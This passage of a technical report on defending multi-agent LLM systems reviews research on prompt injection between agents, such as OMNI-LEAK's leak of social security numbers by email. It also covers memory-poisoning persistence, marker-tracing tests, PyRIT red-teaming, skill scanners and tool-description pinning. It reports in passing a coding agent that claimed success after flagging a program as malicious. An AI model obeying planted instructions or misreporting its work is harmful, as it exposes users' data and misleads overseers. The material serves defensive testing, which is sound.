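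These models date from 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested a six-agent system. Instructions planted in messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time, and attacks that spread through the orchestrator succeeded 28% of the time.

### A weak agent behind a strong orchestrator

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built a personnel assistant with an orchestrator, a database agent and an agent that sends email. The database had a public table and a private one containing employees' social security numbers. The database agent could read the private table only when a user with the right privileges made the request.

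The researchers planted an instruction in a department name in the public table. When a privileged user asked a harmless question, the database agent could read the instruction, fetch the private numbers and get the orchestrator to have them emailed to the attacker. The access control worked as intended, since this user was entitled to see the data.

A run counted as a success only if the attacker's address received the exact data. The table gives the average number of requests per leak when the attacker did not know how the database was organised. Each figure comes from 500 runs.

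| Model used for all agents | Small database | Medium database | Large database |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 20 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 42 | 34 | 56 |
| o4-mini | No leak | No leak | No leak |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leak | No leak | No leak |

The researchers then mixed the most and least resistant models. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini as the other agents, the system leaked once every 6 to 16 requests. With the roles reversed, it leaked at most once every 84 requests. Naik and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini's paraphrase of the planted instruction had hidden its purpose from Claude. A firm that pairs a strong orchestrator with cheaper agents may therefore get little more security than the cheaper model provides.

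Claude's clean record also depended on the attacker's goal. In a version without the email agent, the attacker's instruction was to copy the private data into the public table, and an all-Claude system did so once every 78 to 500 requests.

Naik and colleagues warn that even one leak per 500 requests could expose a 100-person company within five days. That assumes one request per person per day, and that every request comes from a privileged user and touches the poisoned record. Exposure would probably take longer at most companies.

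### Writing, retrieving and using a false memory

A poisoned memory does harm only if the system saves it, retrieves it in a later session and acts on it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured each of these stages separately. They hid text in documents such as news articles, legal filings and code to try to make an assistant save a false memory about its user. Of the 700 pairs of documents and false memories, 500 concerned things like preferences and beliefs, and 200 concerned how an agent should act.

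The table shows how often six models saved the false memory when they controlled their own memory. The last column shows how often they acted on a false memory about agent actions after the system retrieved it for a related task.

| Model | Saved false preference or belief | Saved false rule for agent actions | Acted on the rule after retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
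| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved a false rule for agent actions, but it usually followed one that was already in memory. Pulipaka and colleagues could measure how often it followed such rules because they put false memories directly into the store for the later stages, instead of relying on the few that Claude had saved. If Claude shares a memory store with an agent that saves false rules more often, its own low rate of saving them will not protect it.

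A separate memory manager retrieved the false memory for 90% to 98% of related requests but only 3% to 18% of unrelated ones, so a tester who plants a false preference about contracts and then asks about the weather will probably see nothing wrong.

Across all three stages, the attack succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of related tests for preferences and beliefs, and in 3.0% to 66.0% for agent actions. These figures estimate the overall risk better than the 60% to 89% in the paper's abstract, because that range covers only the last stage.

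The researchers also tried some of the attacks on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and each assistant saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. Because they chose attacks that had already worked, this confirms that the method works on real products but doesn't show how often it would succeed.

The software around the model also affects how many false memories it saves. GPT-5.5 saved fewer when the researchers presented documents and memory tools in the style of Claude or Gemini, so an operator that changes its memory software should repeat the test even if it keeps the same model.

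### How long a poisoned memory lasts

*MemoryDojo* followed agents through many tasks after a single poisoning. The researchers added one instruction to a tool result in the first session, then let the agent continue with ordinary work in banking, travel, messaging or office tasks. They compared five memory systems, all running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. These are the results for instructions that the researchers had tuned to each system:

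| Memory system | Runs where the system stored the instruction | Later tasks where the system retrieved it | Obeyed in the first session | Later tasks where the agent obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.9% | 93.4% | 19.4% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 30.6% | 4.3% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 95.7% | 72.2% | 25.8% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 77.4% | 71.7% | 9.7% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 98.9% | 92.8% | 24.7% | 29.8% |

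In all five systems, the agent obeyed the tuned instruction more often in later tasks than in the session where it first read it, while it obeyed untuned instructions less often in later tasks. A test that ends with the first session could therefore miss most of the harm from a carefully written attack.

Graphiti always stored the tuned instruction but retrieved it in fewer than a third of later tasks. The researchers inspected a banking run with an untuned instruction and found that Graphiti had kept the full text, but its search returned only short facts that left the instruction out. So finding poisoned text in a memory store does not prove that a model has read it.

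The instruction also spread, because when an agent acted on it, the memory system could save a record of that action as a new memory. With A-MEM and a tuned instruction, about 63% of the poisoned retrievals included at least one of these later entries. Deleting the original memory would not have removed the later entries.

Existing memories can change the result. In another test, the researchers filled the memory with about 50 harmless sessions and then mixed the four kinds of work. With Letta, the agent never obeyed the instruction in a later task. With Memora, it obeyed in only 5.3% of later tasks, but at least once in 45% of runs. Tests on a new account with an empty memory may therefore produce very different rates from those for established users.

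*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found an average attack success rate of 50.46% across two agents. Attacks worked better on agents that read and wrote memory more aggressively, so saving less is a possible defence, although it also makes memory less useful.

### How to trace a harmless marker

A tester can follow text through the orchestration layer by planting a harmless marker and looking for it downstream. The marker needs a unique code that software can search for. It also needs a made-up fact, such as an unusual name for a meeting room, because a summary may drop the code but keep the fact. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) makes the point that in attacks, too, the stored memory need not repeat the planted words, as long as it keeps their meaning.

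1. Record the exact input to every model, including role labels, tool descriptions and retrieved memories. The chat history alone is not enough.
2. Plant a different marker at each entry point, such as a ticket, a tool description, a prompt template, a retrieved document and a message from another agent. Use the route that real text would take. OWASP advises testers to put a test document through the real import process instead of pasting it into the prompt.
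3. Make ordinary requests, then search the recorded inputs, the memory store, the messages between agents and the outgoing tool calls. Classify each match as exact, reworded or partial, as *MemoryDojo* does.
4. For each match, note the role label, the agent that received it and that agent's permissions. A marker from a supplier's ticket that reappears as a user instruction has gained authority, even if no agent has acted on it.
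5. Start a new session and make both related and unrelated requests.
6. Delete the original text and repeat the requests. Any marker that still appears comes from a copy.

This shows where text can travel, but not whether an agent will obey it. To check that, the tester can add a harmless instruction to the marker, such as to include a certain word in the subject line of an email to a test mailbox. It also helps to place the marker directly in memory, as Pulipaka and colleagues did, because a later version of the model may save it even if the current one refuses.

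The tester needs a clean run for comparison, as with poisoned tool descriptions. In *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026), the system's accuracy was only 80% without an attack.

### Routing errors, truncated context and failed tools

OWASP recommends testing how an agent system handles failures, including cases where the orchestrator chooses an unexpected agent, the model's input is full, or a tool fails or finishes only part of its work. A marker trace can cover all of these cases.

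To test routing, the tester writes down which agent should handle each request and compares this with the log. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* describes an orchestrator that sends work with compliance requirements to a coding agent that has no compliance safeguards. The final answer might still look fine, so the tester has to check the route too.

When a long conversation fills the model's input, the orchestrator has to drop or summarise older text. The tester can fill a conversation with harmless material and check that the next recorded input still contains the operator's rules. If the marker survives in a summary, the summary should still attribute it to the supplier.

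To test how the orchestrator handles a failed tool, the tester makes a connector return an error containing a marker and a harmless suggestion, such as calling a dummy tool. The orchestrator should report the failure or retry within its normal rules, not follow the suggestion. The tester should also check every claim of success against what happened, because CrewAI's coding agent reported success after flagging a program as malicious.

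### What PyRIT can automate, and what it cannot see

PyRIT is Microsoft's open-source toolkit for red-teaming generative AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), part of a joint project with OWASP, found that PyRIT automates much of testing a model through its prompts. The toolkit can send thousands of prompts in parallel, hold long conversations in which an attacking model adapts to the replies, score the answers and log everything. A team can run it from its software build system and repeat the same tests after each update.

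The evaluation found larger gaps in testing the orchestration layer:

| Task | PyRIT's support in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tracking an agent's internal state | None; PyRIT evaluates the model's replies |
| Simulating attacks across several agents | None built in; PyRIT tests one target at a time |
| Following behaviour over long tasks | Partial; it handles long conversations but does not detect drift |
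| Checking for misuse of tools | Partial; it reads what the model writes about a tool but cannot see the actual call |

PyRIT does have a component called "memory", but this is its own log of the test, not the memory of the agent under test.

The Cloud Security Alliance rates PyRIT's support for testing agents through prompts at 80% and its support for checking the whole system at 40%. These percentages are best read as rough judgements, because the comparison behind them uses ticks and short comments rather than measurements.

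Its example test for memory poisoning consists of 20 chat messages, each sent once, most of them claiming a past permission or a changed rule. A second model judges whether the agent refused. Nothing enters a memory store and there is no later session, so the test measures whether the agent accepts a user's false claims. An agent could refuse all 20 and still save a false preference from a document.

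The example lists 18 refusals, one successful attack and one unclear answer. These figures appear to be sample output, since they come under a heading about the expected format and the plan's next step is to run the test. The plan aims for an attack success rate below 5%, but 20 prompts are too few to establish that. One success in 20 is already 5%, and even with none, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

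PyRIT can supply the requests for a marker trace, but the Cloud Security Alliance notes that checking whether an agent really used a tool or kept a false memory requires data from the agent framework. So PyRIT would have to be connected to the operator's own records of model inputs, memory changes and tool calls.

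## Scanners that read the text

A scanner needs only the text, so an operator can check a skill, prompt template or tool description before connecting it to anything. Tracing a marker, by contrast, requires a working assistant and a full record of its inputs. The main trials of scanners have used skills, and they report recall, which is the share of malicious skills that the scanner flags, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless skills that it flags.

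### From the file to the verdict

The simplest scanners use pattern rules to search each file for listed signs of danger, such as a command that downloads and runs a program, or the path of a folder where computers usually keep passwords. NVIDIA's SkillSpector turns the matches into a risk score and, by default, flags a skill that scores above 50. A scan takes less than a second and can point to the line that matched, but it also flags legitimate tools such as password managers.

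Some characters are invisible on screen but still reach the model, so a character check compares each character's numeric code with a list of invisible or misleading characters and reports any matches. Some of these characters have legitimate uses, for example in emoji and in Persian, so a match is a reason to inspect the text. Rashidi (2026) points out in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* that nothing in MCP requires an approval screen to match what the model receives, so a client should scan and display the raw text.

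A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled malicious or harmless. A basic classifier gives a weight to each word and pair of words, while a more elaborate one is a small language model with extra training for this task. Both produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold for flagging a component.

Some scanners use a language model as a judge. The scanner puts the component's text into a prompt that defines malicious behaviour and asks the model for a verdict, often with a probability. The judge can assess, for example, whether a skill for resizing photos has any reason to open a password file. But hostile text could also manipulate the judge, so the prompt should tell it to treat the component's text as untrusted.

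The fifth type uses a model's attention, the internal weights that determine how strongly each part of a text affects how the model processes the rest. The scanner selects the passages that receive the most attention and sends only those to a judge.

### Twelve scanner set-ups on the same skills

*MalSkillBench* compared nine skill scanners in twelve configurations, using 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. Besides the 703 skills from ClawHub, the malicious set includes 3,214 that the researchers generated with a language model and 27 from the scanners' own test files. The researchers ran each generated skill in an isolated container and kept it only if they found evidence of the intended attack. These are seven of the twelve results:

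| Scanner | Method | Recall | Harmless skills flagged, out of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | Rules and a language model | 98.4% | 937 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, model mode | Rules and a language model | 92.7% | 1,465 |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 620 |
| SkillScan-Security | Rules | 84.0% | 2,542 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | Rules | 35.6% | 384 |
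| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 82 |
| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 4 |

None of the twelve scanners combined high recall with few false alarms. Sentry's scanner missed only 64 malicious skills but flagged almost a quarter of the harmless ones. The harmless skills were ClawHub's most downloaded, which the researchers assumed were clean because they had passed the platform's screening. Attackers had inflated download numbers on ClawHub, so a few of these alarms may have been correct.

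Most scanners did worse when the attack was in the written instructions instead of the code. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of the code attacks but 74.8% of the instruction attacks, and Cisco's rules caught 46.9% and 18.7%. AI-Infra-Guard caught only 35.8% of the attacks in which a skill's instructions told the agent to put biased or false content into its answers. According to the paper's abstract, the strongest scanner also "collapses" on instruction attacks, but in the detailed results Sentry's scanner caught 97.6% of them. Sentry's scanner used a different language model from the other two, so its lead may come partly from the model.

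On the ClawHub skills alone, VirusTotal's recall rose from 21.6% to 87.9% and AI-Infra-Guard's fell from 86.6% to 74.0%, putting VirusTotal ahead. Most of the ClawHub skills deliver conventional malware, which antivirus engines are built to recognise. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of these malware skills but only 3 of the 33 skills that stole credentials. An operator who wants to find poisoned instructions should ask a vendor for recall on instruction attacks, because a high overall figure may come from a test set full of ordinary malware.

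The researchers also tried eleven tools made for other purposes. Detectors built to find prompt injection in chats and documents worked poorly on skills. One of them, Attention Tracker, flagged every skill in the benchmark. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged only 6 harmless skills but missed 87% of the malicious ones. Many prompt injection detectors look for instructions in material that should contain only data. A skill consists entirely of instructions, so finding them there doesn't indicate an attack.

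### Using attention to find the passage

Attention can still be useful if the scanner uses it to rank passages instead of to reach a verdict. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, built a scanner on the assumption that a hidden instruction has to draw a model's attention to have any effect. It works in four steps:

1. A program splits the skill into passages along its headings, paragraphs, lists and code blocks.
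2. A very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, reads the whole skill with a prompt asking it to understand the instructions, not to look for anything malicious.
3. The scanner averages the attention that each token receives in the model's last four layers, adds up these averages within each passage, and keeps the five passages with the highest totals.
4. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judges each of the five with a little surrounding text. The scanner flags the skill if any passage scores above a threshold.

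In the laboratory test, the scanner caught 11 of 21 malicious skills and flagged none of the 120 harmless ones. The same judge caught 10 of the 21 when it scored every passage, so reading less text did not reduce recall. The five chosen passages included the planted instruction in about 18 of the 21 skills, which means the judge caused most of the misses. The recall of 52% is a very rough estimate because the test included only 21 malicious skills.

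The researchers then scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces. Two of the researchers reviewed 359 flagged skills and confirmed 131 (36%) as malicious. They report that 83% of the alarms were correct, but that figure excludes 121 skills on which the reviewers disagreed and 80 tools for offensive security work.

The attention-based scanner flagged 109 of the 131, compared with 81 for the same judge reading each skill in full. Its advantage was greatest for skills that hid a harmful step among pages of ordinary instructions, where it found 68 of 82 and the full reading found 37. These figures cover only skills that at least one of the two methods flagged, so the number that both missed is unknown. The full reading found 22 malicious skills that the attention-based scanner missed, which is a good reason to use both.

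Using both would be cheap. Etteib and colleagues estimate that judging the selected passages cost $34 for the whole collection and full readings would have cost about $76. In their abstract, they call the saving an order of magnitude, but the judge received only 2.84 times less text. Even full readings would cost less than a tenth of a cent per skill, so the hours that two people spent reviewing 359 flagged skills were probably worth far more.

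### Rules that collect evidence for a small model

Some firms will not send their prompts and skills to an outside model. A small model can run on their own computers, but it tends to overlook a harmful step spread over several files. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillLite, a scanner designed for this situation. Pattern rules first collect everything sensitive that the skill does, such as reading credentials, contacting a server or skipping a request for approval. A small model then reads the skill's main instruction file and lists the abilities that its stated purpose should require. Finally, the model compares this list with the collected evidence, including the surrounding lines from each file, and decides whether the purpose justifies the behaviour.

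The researchers compared SkillLite with existing scanners on three datasets. The third contains the 157 malicious skills confirmed in the January marketplace study and 299 harmless ones. Each cell gives the recall and then the false-positive rate:

| Scanner | MalSkillBench | SkillTrustBench | Confirmed marketplace skills | Seconds per skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillLite | 86.9% / 5.1% | 96.1% / 5.0% | 73.7% / 4.8% | 19–29 |
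| AI-Infra-Guard | 91.1% / 23.0% | 90.2% / 23.7% | 87.3% / 16.7% | 84–97 |
| SkillWard | 60.7% / 0.8% | 82.1% / 0.5% | 7.1% / 0.3% | 19–33 |
| SkillSpector, rules only | 47.8% / 20.7% | 86.7% / 27.9% | 15.9% / 13.7% | Under 1 |

SkillLite's main advantage is that it raises fewer false alarms. On the marketplace skills, AI-Infra-Guard found about 137 of the 157 harmful ones and SkillLite about 116. But AI-Infra-Guard also flagged 50 of the 299 harmless skills, while SkillLite flagged only 14. Ou and colleagues rank SkillLite first, narrowly (0.807 to 0.797), by a score that combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. An operator who has time for the extra reviews might reasonably prefer AI-Infra-Guard.

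When the researchers removed the comparison with the stated purpose, SkillLite's recall on SkillTrustBench fell from 96.1% to 29.2%. The model still had the evidence but no basis for treating it as suspicious, so it passed most of the malicious skills.

SkillWard found 82% of the malicious skills in one dataset and 7% in another, so a scanner's recall on one dataset is a poor guide to its recall elsewhere. Error rates also depend on the underlying model. AI-Infra-Guard flagged 23.0% of MalSkillBench's harmless skills when Ou and colleagues ran it with the small model Gemma 4 E4B, but 15.5% in the benchmark's own trial with GPT-5.4 mini. An operator who changes the model behind a scanner should measure its error rates again.

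### Unfamiliar attacks and unfamiliar harmless skills

A classifier can score well by recognising near-copies of skills it saw in training. In a collection like January's, where one actor made many of the malicious skills from a template, a random split would put copies in both the training set and the test set, so the score would partly measure whether the classifier had memorised the template. A stricter test holds out whole families of similar malicious skills, or whole sources of skills, from training.

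Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) ran all three kinds of test in *SkillScreen*. Their classifier, also called SkillScreen, has two billion parameters. It reads a skill's main instruction file followed by the sentence "This AI agent skill is malicious", and scores how well the text supports that sentence. They used 9,740 skills from eleven collections, including MalSkillBench.

| Skills in the test | Recall | False-positive rate | False-positive rate when recall is 99% |
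|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection from the same sources | 98.1% | 1.7% | 6.6% |
| Malicious families not seen in training | 95.6% | 3.3% | 22.6% |
| Sources not seen in training | 97.3% | 36.0% | 50.5% |

Recall hardly changed, so SkillScreen could recognise new attacks, but it was much worse at recognising new kinds of harmless skill. Nearly all the harmless skills used to set its threshold for the third test came from one collection, and the classifier had in effect learned what harmless skills looked like there.

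The harmless skills from unfamiliar sources came from only two collections. One contains 90 harmless skills and 90 malicious ones that share a template and differ only in their commands. SkillScreen flagged all 180. The other contains 455 harmless skills about security tools, and SkillScreen flagged roughly a quarter of them. The 36% false-positive rate is reason for caution, but another pair of collections could produce a very different rate.

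GPT-5.5, a large general model acting as a judge without any examples, made the opposite mistake. It caught only 72.1% of the malicious skills from unseen families and 42.8% of those from unseen sources, but it flagged fewer than 1% of the harmless skills in both held-out tests, including none of the 90 from the template. GPT-5.5 had no special training for this task, so its lower recall on unseen sources suggests that those malicious skills were harder to recognise for any scanner that relies on general knowledge.

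Judges' thresholds are also hard to adjust. GPT-5.5 and the three other models tested as judges each reported at most a few dozen different probabilities, which left many skills with the same score. A threshold low enough to catch 99% of the malicious skills from unseen families would also have flagged at least 87% of the harmless ones. SkillScreen gives finer scores, so its threshold can be set more precisely. It is also cheap to run, processing 1,000 skills in about four and a half minutes on part of one graphics processor, while the larger judges cost $4.30 to $8.80 per 1,000.

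Huang and colleagues recommend training on harmless skills from more sources. An operator can also measure the false-positive rate on the text it uses by scanning the prompts, skills and descriptions it has already approved. This requires no malicious samples.

### Why most alarms are false

A false-positive rate of 1% looks low, but malicious skills are much rarer than that. In the January study, researchers confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, which leaves 98,223 others. Suppose that all of those are harmless, and that a scanner has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%:

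- True alarms: 95% of 157 is about 149.
- False alarms: 1% of 98,223 is about 982.
- Share of alarms that are right: 149 out of 1,131, or about 13%.

In general, if r is the recall, f the false-positive rate and p the proportion of components that are malicious, the share of alarms that are right is

r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p)).

When p is very small, the result depends mostly on the false-positive rate, f. Raising recall from 95% to 100% would add only 8 true alarms, while halving f would remove 491 false ones. For half of the alarms to be true, f would have to be about 0.15%.

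Both rates in this example are assumptions, and they are better than what most real scanners achieved. The next table applies measured rates to the same 98,380 skills:

| Scanner and test | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillScreen, unseen families | 150 | 3,241 | 4.4% |
| SkillLite, confirmed marketplace skills | 116 | 4,715 | 2.4% |
| Sentry in full mode, MalSkillBench | 154 | 23,009 | 0.7% |
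| VirusTotal, MalSkillBench | 34 | 98 | 26% |

These projections come from different test sets, so they can't be used to rank the scanners. The result for VirusTotal is especially uncertain because its false-positive rate is based on four alarms. The January count is also a minimum. If 1% of skills were malicious, about half the alarms from the scanner with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would be correct.

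False alarms are a much smaller problem for a firm that scans only the skills it plans to install. The same imaginary scanner would wrongly flag about one in every hundred harmless skills, so a firm that checks fifty would usually have no false alarms or one to investigate. A marketplace operator would have more than a thousand, which would take one reviewer almost 190 hours at ten minutes each.

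### What a second check changes

A second check examines only the components that the first scanner flagged. Suppose it confirms 90% of the malicious skills it receives and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless ones. True alarms fall from 149 to 134, and false alarms fall from 982 to 49, so the share of alarms that are correct rises from 13% to 73%. But the two checks together miss 23 malicious skills, while the first scanner alone misses 8.

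This calculation assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic. The harmless skills that the first scanner flagged are probably the ones that look most dangerous, so a similar scanner is likely to flag them too. If the second check cleared only half of the false alarms, the share of correct alarms would rise to just 21%.

Huang and colleagues set SkillScreen to catch about 99% of malicious skills, which gave a false-positive rate of 21.4%, and had GPT-5.5 judge everything it flagged. Together, they caught 71.8% of the malicious skills from unseen families, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. At these rates, SkillScreen alone would raise about 155 true alarms and 21,000 false ones on the January collection. Adding GPT-5.5 would leave about 113 true alarms and 590 false ones, raising the share of alarms that are correct from 0.7% to 16%.

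GPT-5.5 alone had almost the same error rates when it judged every skill, with 72.1% recall and 0.7% false positives. The first scan therefore saved money by reducing the number of skills GPT-5.5 had to judge, but barely improved accuracy. On skills from unseen sources, the pair's recall dropped to 42.7%.

*MalSkillBench* found a similar trade-off when it required three tools to agree. The false-positive rate fell below 2%, but recall fell to about 36%. An operator who must not miss attacks should therefore not let a second scanner clear alarms automatically, but can use it to rank alarms for human review.

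A second check works better if it uses different evidence, such as how the skill behaves when run in isolation or what the person who requested it says it is for. Human review also has limits. In Etteib and colleagues' study, the two reviewers, both with several years of security experience, could not agree on a third of the flagged skills.

### What a scan of the text cannot settle

Some instructions are harmful in one firm and correct in another. An instruction to copy every contract to an outside address could come from an attacker or from a firm that uses an outside lawyer. Comparing the instruction with the component's purpose does not distinguish the two cases, because sending contracts fits the purpose of a contracts assistant. In most of SkillLite's remaining misses, the harmful behaviour similarly seemed consistent with the skill's purpose. Only someone who knows the firm's arrangements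 can decide whether the address is right.

A scanner also judges only the text it receives. SkillScreen's main version reads only the main instruction file, so it cannot find harmful code elsewhere in the package. A version that also reads the supporting files reached 99.0% recall with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, but the test skills came from the same collection as the training skills. Even a scan of every file would have passed the landing-page skill, because its makers later replaced the page it linked to.

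Attackers who know a scanner's rules can revise a component until it passes, so if the attacker is determined, a clean result is weaker evidence that the component is safe than the scanner's recall suggests.

There is little evidence on how well scanners work on the rest of the instruction layer. Rashidi tried a simple text filter on tool descriptions and other connector metadata. It flagged none of 25 harmless descriptions but missed four of eight planted attacks, a sample too small to give a reliable rate. Tool descriptions and system prompts are often much shorter than skills and contain no code, so they lack much of the evidence that the better scanners use. An operator who wants to scan them should first test the scanner on its own approved prompts, with a few harmless test instructions added, and count the false alarms and the missed instructions.

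## Comparing text with an approved version to find drift

A scanner can miss a harmful instruction that looks ordinary, but pinning will catch it if somebody adds it after approval. Deciding what to do about each mismatch is harder than detecting it.

### The pinning procedure

For a connector, pinning works like this:

1. Collect every field that the model sees. This includes each tool's name and description, the names, descriptions and permitted values of its inputs, and any general instructions from the server.
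2. Put the fields in a standard form. Sort the tools by name and the fields within each tool alphabetically, and always use the same text encoding. Leave the wording alone, including any invisible characters, because the model receives those too.
3. Compute a fingerprint of each tool with a standard function such as SHA-256, and another of the whole list. The second fingerprint reveals tools that the server has added or removed.
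4. Store the fingerprints with the approval, together with the full text, the server's address, its version number, a fingerprint of any installed package, the reviewer's name and the date.
5. Whenever the application fetches the list, recompute the fingerprints before the model receives anything.
6. If they match, load the tools. If they don't, hold back the new text and put it in a queue for review beside the old text.

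Let F be the fields, N the function that puts them in standard form, and H the fingerprint function. The application loads a tool only if H(N(F now)) = H(N(F approved)).

While a change waits for review, the application can block the tool or keep giving the model the approved description. Blocking is safer for a tool that sends email or deletes files. Keeping the old description lets people keep working, but calls may fail if the server now requires different inputs.

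The approved text and the current text have to be put into the same standard form before they are compared. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, compared stored fingerprints of connector descriptions with fresh ones and found 781 mismatches. Of these, 34 were false alarms, because one program had removed stray spaces before computing the fingerprint and the other had not.

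The same procedure works for system prompts, skills and chat templates. An operator should pin a prompt template before the application fills its slots, since the filled version differs with every request. Memories and retrieved documents change in normal use, so they usually have no approved version to compare with.

### One changed description

Suppose the firm from the first section approved version 2.3 of its currency converter, with the description "Converts an amount between two currencies at today's rate." Later, the server returns "Converts an amount between two currencies at yesterday's closing rate." The fingerprints of the converter and the whole tool list no longer match the approved ones, but the fingerprints of the other tools still do. The application holds back the new description and shows a reviewer both sentences.

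The version number helps the reviewer decide how urgent the change is:

| Description | Version number | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Nothing has changed in the text | Load the tool |
| Changed | 2.3 → 2.4, and the release notes mention the new rate | Routine update | Review in the normal queue |
| Changed | Still 2.3 | A careless edit or tampering | Block the tool and ask the supplier |
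| Same | 2.3 → 2.4 | The code may have changed | Load or hold the tool according to its permissions, and review the code |

A new version number is weak evidence that a change is legitimate, because anyone who controls the release process can raise the number. The poisoned Amazon Q extension went out as version 1.84.0, an official release. A reviewer should therefore read the changed text even when it comes with a new version number.

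Operators have to keep their own copies of earlier tool definitions for comparison, because the official MCP registry has no field for them. *Same Name, Different Server* examined 72,606 version records in the registry in August 2026, and none contained tool definitions.

### How often connector descriptions change

Bharti reconstructed 120 snapshots of the official registry from 30 April to 28 July 2026. The snapshots include 19,099 servers, and the registry grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers in that time. Bharti studied the registry's own summaries of each server, which are limited to 100 characters, rather than the tool descriptions that a model reads. The study's rates are therefore only a rough guide to how many mismatches pinning will produce.

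The table shows the share of servers that changed at least once after a given starting date, averaged over many starting dates:

| Time since the start | Description changed | Any part of the registry entry changed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3.3% | 11.9% |
| 60 days | 5.5% | 16.3% |
| 89 days | 6.9% | 19.1% |

The 30-day figures are the most reliable. The 89-day figures come from only nine starting dates, all early in the study and close together.

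Among servers that appeared in enough snapshots to compare, 75.2% never changed their entry, while the most active 5% made 61.2% of all changes. Extrapolating from the daily rate therefore greatly overestimates the share of servers that change within 30 days. In a typical interval, about 1.47% of servers changed per day. If every server were equally likely to change each day, about 36% (1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰) would have changed within 30 days, but the measured figure was 11.9%.

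Descriptions changed most often on new servers. Among 5,594 servers that Bharti could follow for ten weeks, the rate fell from 3.6 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 0.7 in the tenth. An operator who approves a newly published connector should therefore expect more mismatches from it than from an older one.

*Same Name, Different Server* gives a breakdown by type of change. It compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one:

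| Change between versions | Share of these servers |
|---|---|
| Description changed | 36.4% |
| Package added | 11.1% |
| Server address added | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 9.4% |
| Server address removed | 6.6% |
| Server moved to a different host | 4.2% |

The 36.4% covers only servers with more than one version, over a period of up to eleven months, so it is not directly comparable with Bharti's 6.9%. When all 21,643 servers in the registry are counted, the share falls to about 15%.

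The study also reports that 40.6% of the 8,900 servers changed "silently", meaning that a description or destination changed while the server's identifiers stayed the same. Because the study compared published versions, each of these changes still came with a new version record. The version number therefore helps to explain them, and they are not evidence of secret edits.

The 370 servers that moved to a different host deserve more attention because the connector keeps its name while another machine answers its requests, and the protocol does not notify applications that have already installed it. According to the study, most of these moves are routine. But neither the registry nor an application can distinguish a routine move from a takeover, so the study recommends that applications pin the host's address and ask users to approve any change.

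### Audit verdicts that were already out of date

An audit verdict applies only to the text that the auditor read. Bharti runs a scanner that uses a language model to assess registry descriptions, and compared the scanner's 18,543 current verdicts with the live registry. In 747 cases (4.0%), the description had changed since the scan.

Of these stale verdicts, 379 (51%) were already out of date when the scanner issued them, because it had read an old copy of the registry. These made up about 2% of all verdicts. The other 368 became stale later. The figures come from one scanner, and nobody else can check them because Bharti has not released the scanner's records.

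Expiry dates would have helped little, since only 13 of the 747 verdicts had passed theirs. Bharti's scanner now marks a verdict as stale when the description's fingerprint no longer matches, and it does not assess a copy of the registry more than 24 hours old. A firm that relies on someone else's audit can ask for the fingerprint of the text the auditor examined and compare it with that of the current text.

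Bharti also tested whether an auditor could save work by rechecking only the servers that had changed most often. Rechecking the top 5% caught about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next, and about 10% once new servers were included. Past changes helped predict future ones, but only 5% of servers had any earlier description change. Bharti recommends comparing every fingerprint and periodically re-auditing the whole registry. A firm with a few dozen connectors can compare them all with almost no effort.

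### What the July 2026 revision of MCP changed

The version of the standard released on 28 July 2026 has new rules for refreshing tool lists (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server must now state how long an application may treat its list as fresh and whether different users may share a stored copy. The revision also moved change notices to a separate stream that applications must subscribe to.

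The freshness period, `ttlMs`, is given in milliseconds. A value of 300,000, for example, suggests that the application can use its stored list for five minutes. After that, the application should fetch the list again when it next needs it. A change notice makes the stored copy stale immediately. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), the period is only a hint, so the server may change its tools before the time runs out. If a refresh fails, the application may keep using the old copy.

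These rules cover when an application should fetch a list, but not whether anyone has approved its contents. They work well with pinning as long as the application checks the fingerprints at every fetch. Until the next fetch, the model keeps receiving the copy that already passed the check.

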